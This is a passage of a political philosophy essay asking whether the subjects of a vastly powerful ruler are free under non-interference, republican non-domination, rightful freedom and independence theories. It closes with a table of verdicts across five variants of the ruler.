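If neither "free" nor "unfree" seems right, perhaps the subjects are somewhat free, or free in some matters and unfree in others. Pettit's theory allows for both. He often says that people are free "to the extent that" they have protection, and he is concerned with protecting a limited set of basic liberties. Moen explains that people must widely regard a basic liberty as important in a normal life. Pettit's list includes speech, worship, movement, owning property and criticising the government.

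This seems just what people bargaining with a powerful ruler would need. They might never get complete protection, but they could ask for protection in religion first and politics later, and each concession would make them freer.

The ruler's powers don't correspond one-to-one with its subjects' liberties, because some powers threaten many liberties at once. Suppose the ruler offers to give up one power for good, and its subjects can choose between its powers to silence them, to stop them from travelling and to remake them. Removing either of the first two would secure a recognised liberty, while the third doesn't correspond to one, so a count of protected liberties would favour the first two. But a ruler that could still remake people would have little use for silencing them, because it could change what they wanted to say. The power to kill also threatens every liberty. A human government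 that promises to leave religion alone gives up something definite, since it mostly acts through laws and officials concerned with particular matters. This ruler could keep the same promise and give up almost none of its power. Counting protected liberties would therefore mislead the subjects, who should bargain over the ruler's most general powers before they bargain over particular areas of life.

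If freedom comes in degrees, we can measure both how likely the ruler is to leave people's choices open and how well anything protects those choices if the ruler changes its mind. In human societies the two usually rise and fall together. Moen discusses what he calls Carter's equivalent-judgments thesis, the claim that pure negative and republican freedom, though different ideas, lead to the same judgements about how free people are and how to make them freer. He thinks the thesis holds for Pettit's version of republican freedom, because the laws that prevent domination also keep more courses of action open.

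Under a far more capable ruler, people's protection from interference and the courses of action open to them can change separately. If a ruler that would never have interfered accepted an unbreakable restraint, its subjects would be much better protected but would have no new courses of action. If it kept all its power but stopped objecting to something its subjects often wanted to do, they would have more courses of action without being any better protected. Calling one group "70% free" and another "50% free" would hide which kind of freedom each had. Reporting two figures would be more honest, though people would still have to decide how much of one kind to give up for the other.

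The philosopher Gerald Gaus uses an example to distinguish security from freedom. In the 1990s, a former Soviet general in Ukraine secretly keeps a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby. He never fires them, and he eventually gives them up. Gaus accepts that he was less secure than he thought while the general had the missiles, but he finds it absurd to say that he became freer when the general gave them up.

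*Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* defends the republicans. Some of them deny that the general makes people less free, because he has no social relationship with the people he could kill and they never consider him when they decide what to do. The paper rejects this argument because someone can depend on another person's will without knowing it. It agrees with Gaus that, on the republican view, the general makes people less free, but denies that this is absurd. It treats robustness as a test of institutions, not a direct measure of how many choices people have. The general's missiles reveal a fault in the system that is supposed to protect everyone, because nobody is monitoring them.

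This seems right about the general, and it helps explain why calling the ruler's subjects unfree can sound both true and exaggerated. They lack protection, although their daily choices are open. But people usually look for faults in an institution in order to repair it. Governments could send inspectors to Ukraine, but the subjects have nobody to send. For them, a definition of freedom that measures institutions might add nothing to the fact that they have no working ones.

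### A word without a fixed core

Philosophers may be unable to agree on a definition of freedom because there isn't one to find. *Freedom Properly Understood* calls freedom a notorious example of the "essentially contested concepts" that occupy political theorists. The British philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced that phrase in 1956 for concepts such as art and democracy, whose users keep disputing how to apply them and have good arguments on several sides. On this view, people who disagree about whether the ruler's subjects are free aren't necessarily confused, and we shouldn't expect a discovery to end the argument.

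A related suggestion is that freedom is a cluster concept. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that board games, card games and ball games have no single feature in common, only features that overlap. Similarly, a free person might be someone who meets enough of the following conditions, none of them essential: nobody hinders her, nobody could hinder her at will, she has a say in how others govern her, her wants are her own, and she ranks below nobody.

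This approach handles the case of the slave surprisingly well. His master leaves him alone, but other people would stop him from voting, somebody could sell him, and he ranks below all his free neighbours. A subject of a ruler that makes no demands can vote in her own town, nobody can sell her, and she ranks below no other human being, but she has no say over the ruler and no protection from it. So someone who treats freedom as a cluster can firmly call the slave unfree and hesitate about the subject. Many people would probably react this way, and neither non-interference nor non-domination explains the hesitation very well.

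But a cluster gives little guidance when its features conflict. If one arrangement gave the subjects a say and another gave them protection, they couldn't use the concept to decide which feature matters more. Anyone who wanted to call the subjects free could also abuse the concept by giving more weight to whichever features the subjects happened to have. Carter and Shnayderman warn that "versatility" in a theory of freedom can turn into vacuity, because the theory's defenders can answer every counterexample by saying that it concerns the wrong kind of possibility. They are writing about independence, but a cluster is even more versatile.

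It also offers an easy way to give up freedom in stages. The subjects might stop expecting a say in how they are ruled, and decide that a say was never essential to freedom. A century later they might decide the same about protection. At each stage they could truthfully claim that people had always disagreed about what the word meant. Gallie's account contains a partial safeguard, since he thought the people in such a dispute must all accept the authority of an original example. If that example is the Roman citizen who had no master, nobody could quietly drop the requirement of having no master. But fixing that requirement makes the concept a good deal less flexible than it first seemed.

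A concept also stays contested only as long as people disagree about it. If a ruler altered everyone who called its subjects unfree so that they no longer thought so, the disagreement would end, but the ruler would not have shown that those people were wrong.

### What the subjects would need the word for

The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams proposed constructing a conception of freedom to meet people's present needs, rather than beginning with a search for a definition. In "From Freedom to Liberty", a 2001 lecture reprinted in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams 2005), he says that philosophy can supply only the outline of a value like freedom, and that the rest comes from history and from what people now need the value for. They need it when they shape their own institutions, and when they argue with or have to live alongside people who would shape them differently.

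One purpose of the concept of freedom is to keep an honest record of what people lose. Williams stressed, against Dworkin, that we understand some desirable measures as taking away freedom. In Queloz's reconstruction of the debate, both the winners and the losers of a rightful decision need a word for what the losers have lost. If the winners can't acknowledge that loss, they will find it hard to keep the losers' consent or to go on living with them as fellow citizens.

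The same goes for a ruler that acts rarely and well. Suppose it stops a war that one province was determined to fight. On Dworkin's account, it could tell the province that nobody there had lost any liberty. On Williams's account, it should say that it had taken away some of their freedom and thought that saving lives justified the loss. People in the province could then argue that the ruler had underestimated the loss, or that it could have saved the same lives by taking away less freedom.

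The subjects would also need the word to describe what they lack even when the ruler has not interfered with them. If "unfree" applied only to people whom the ruler had stopped, nobody could use it to explain to a child how a peaceful century under the ruler differed from a peaceful century without one. They can explain this difference with the idea of non-domination, and use non-interference to describe what they lose when the ruler acts. People who built a conception of freedom for these purposes would therefore want to keep both ideas, and the three-part formula lets them do so with their existing vocabulary. They probably shouldn't reserve "liberty" for one idea and "freedom" for the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attempts to separate the two words, including Williams's, have not caught on.

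A critic could object that needs are a bad guide for people in this position, because what the subjects need most may be peace of mind. If they can't change their ruler, a conception of freedom that lets them feel free would serve them better than one that makes them miserable. But deliberately constructing such a conception would mean giving in to the ruler and using philosophy to excuse it.

Williams provides the basis for an answer in the preceding chapter, on human rights. When the people in a society accept those who have power over them, he thinks it important to ask how far that power produced their acceptance. His examples are theocratic governments and societies that keep women in subordinate roles. If women accept their role mainly because powerful men have arranged for them to believe in it, their acceptance does little to justify it. By the same reasoning, if subjects need a more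 comforting definition of freedom only because they can't get rid of their ruler, the ruler's power has created that need, and the need is poor evidence about what freedom should mean.

The subjects might change their minds for a good reason, such as learning that their ruler really could not want to override anyone. They might then decide that its strength alone had never made them unfree. To check whether they had learned something or merely given up, they could imagine being offered a reliable way to restrain the ruler, with no drawbacks. If they would still say that they had been free all along, their new view may be sincere. If they would immediately start calling their earlier life servitude, they had accepted the new view only because they had no way to restrain the ruler. A ruler that had already remade them could also spoil this test by making sure that they said they had always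 been free.

None of these proposals gives the subjects a strong reason to redefine freedom. The useful ones make existing ideas more precise, and the ones that would most change the verdict are the easiest to misuse. However, the subjects do have a reason to specify what they would be free from when they ask whether they are free.

### The verdicts on the five variants

The table applies the main conceptions of freedom to the five variants of the case. It covers only the subjects' freedom in relation to the ruler, not to one another. The first column gives the verdicts under Hobbes's idea that people are free if nothing stops them from doing what they want.

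| The ruler | Getting what one wants | Non-interference | Rightful freedom | Non-domination | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never acts | Free | Free in whatever it would allow | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| acts rarely, for their good | Free unless it thwarts them | Free in whatever it would allow | Disputed | Unfree | Unfree |
| could not want to harm them | Free unless it thwarts them out of kindness | Free in whatever it would allow | Free unless it makes a mistake | Disputed | Disputed |
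| is subject to their working veto or exit | Free | Free except in what they let it block | Free | Disputed | Free except in what they let it block |
| once rewrote their desires | Free | Disputed | Disputed | Unfree | Unfree |

Defenders of rightful freedom would disagree about the ruler that rarely acts because they disagree about what it may rightly do. Most would probably let it stop a war, but those who share Dworkin's belief in ethical independence would say it has no right to stop a marriage.

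Republicans, who define freedom as non-domination, don't agree on whether people are free under a ruler that could not want to harm them, because they haven't settled whether strength alone gives the ruler the power to interfere. If it doesn't, the subjects are free as long as the ruler's character also rules out overriding them. The same doubt affects freedom as independence, which for List and Valentini depends only on whether interference occurs in possible worlds close to our own. As Moen interprets them, a world is close if the interferer would be likely to reach it by trying. This ruler would easily succeed if it tried, but if it can't want to try, there may be no possible world in which it interferes.

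Pettit and Lovett should both call a subject free if she can veto anything the ruler would do to her, but not if only a majority can veto it. A right to leave frees only the subjects who are able to leave.

A veto also shows why approval matters more to Pettit than to believers in non-interference or independence. If subjects let the ruler block something when they could have refused, they are like the man who gave his friend the key to the alcohol cupboard, and only Pettit would say that they lose no freedom.

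The case of the ruler that once rewrote its subjects' desires produces the most awkward results. On Hobbes's view, the subjects are free however drastic the change was. For believers in non-interference, the answer depends on whether the change left them unable to do something or merely uninterested in doing it. Believers in rightful freedom would agree that the ruler wronged its subjects, but they think a wrong reduces liberty only if it is also a constraint, so they would still have to decide whether changing what a person wants constrains her. On Pettit's theory, the subjects are clearly unfree, but only because of the power the ruler still has.
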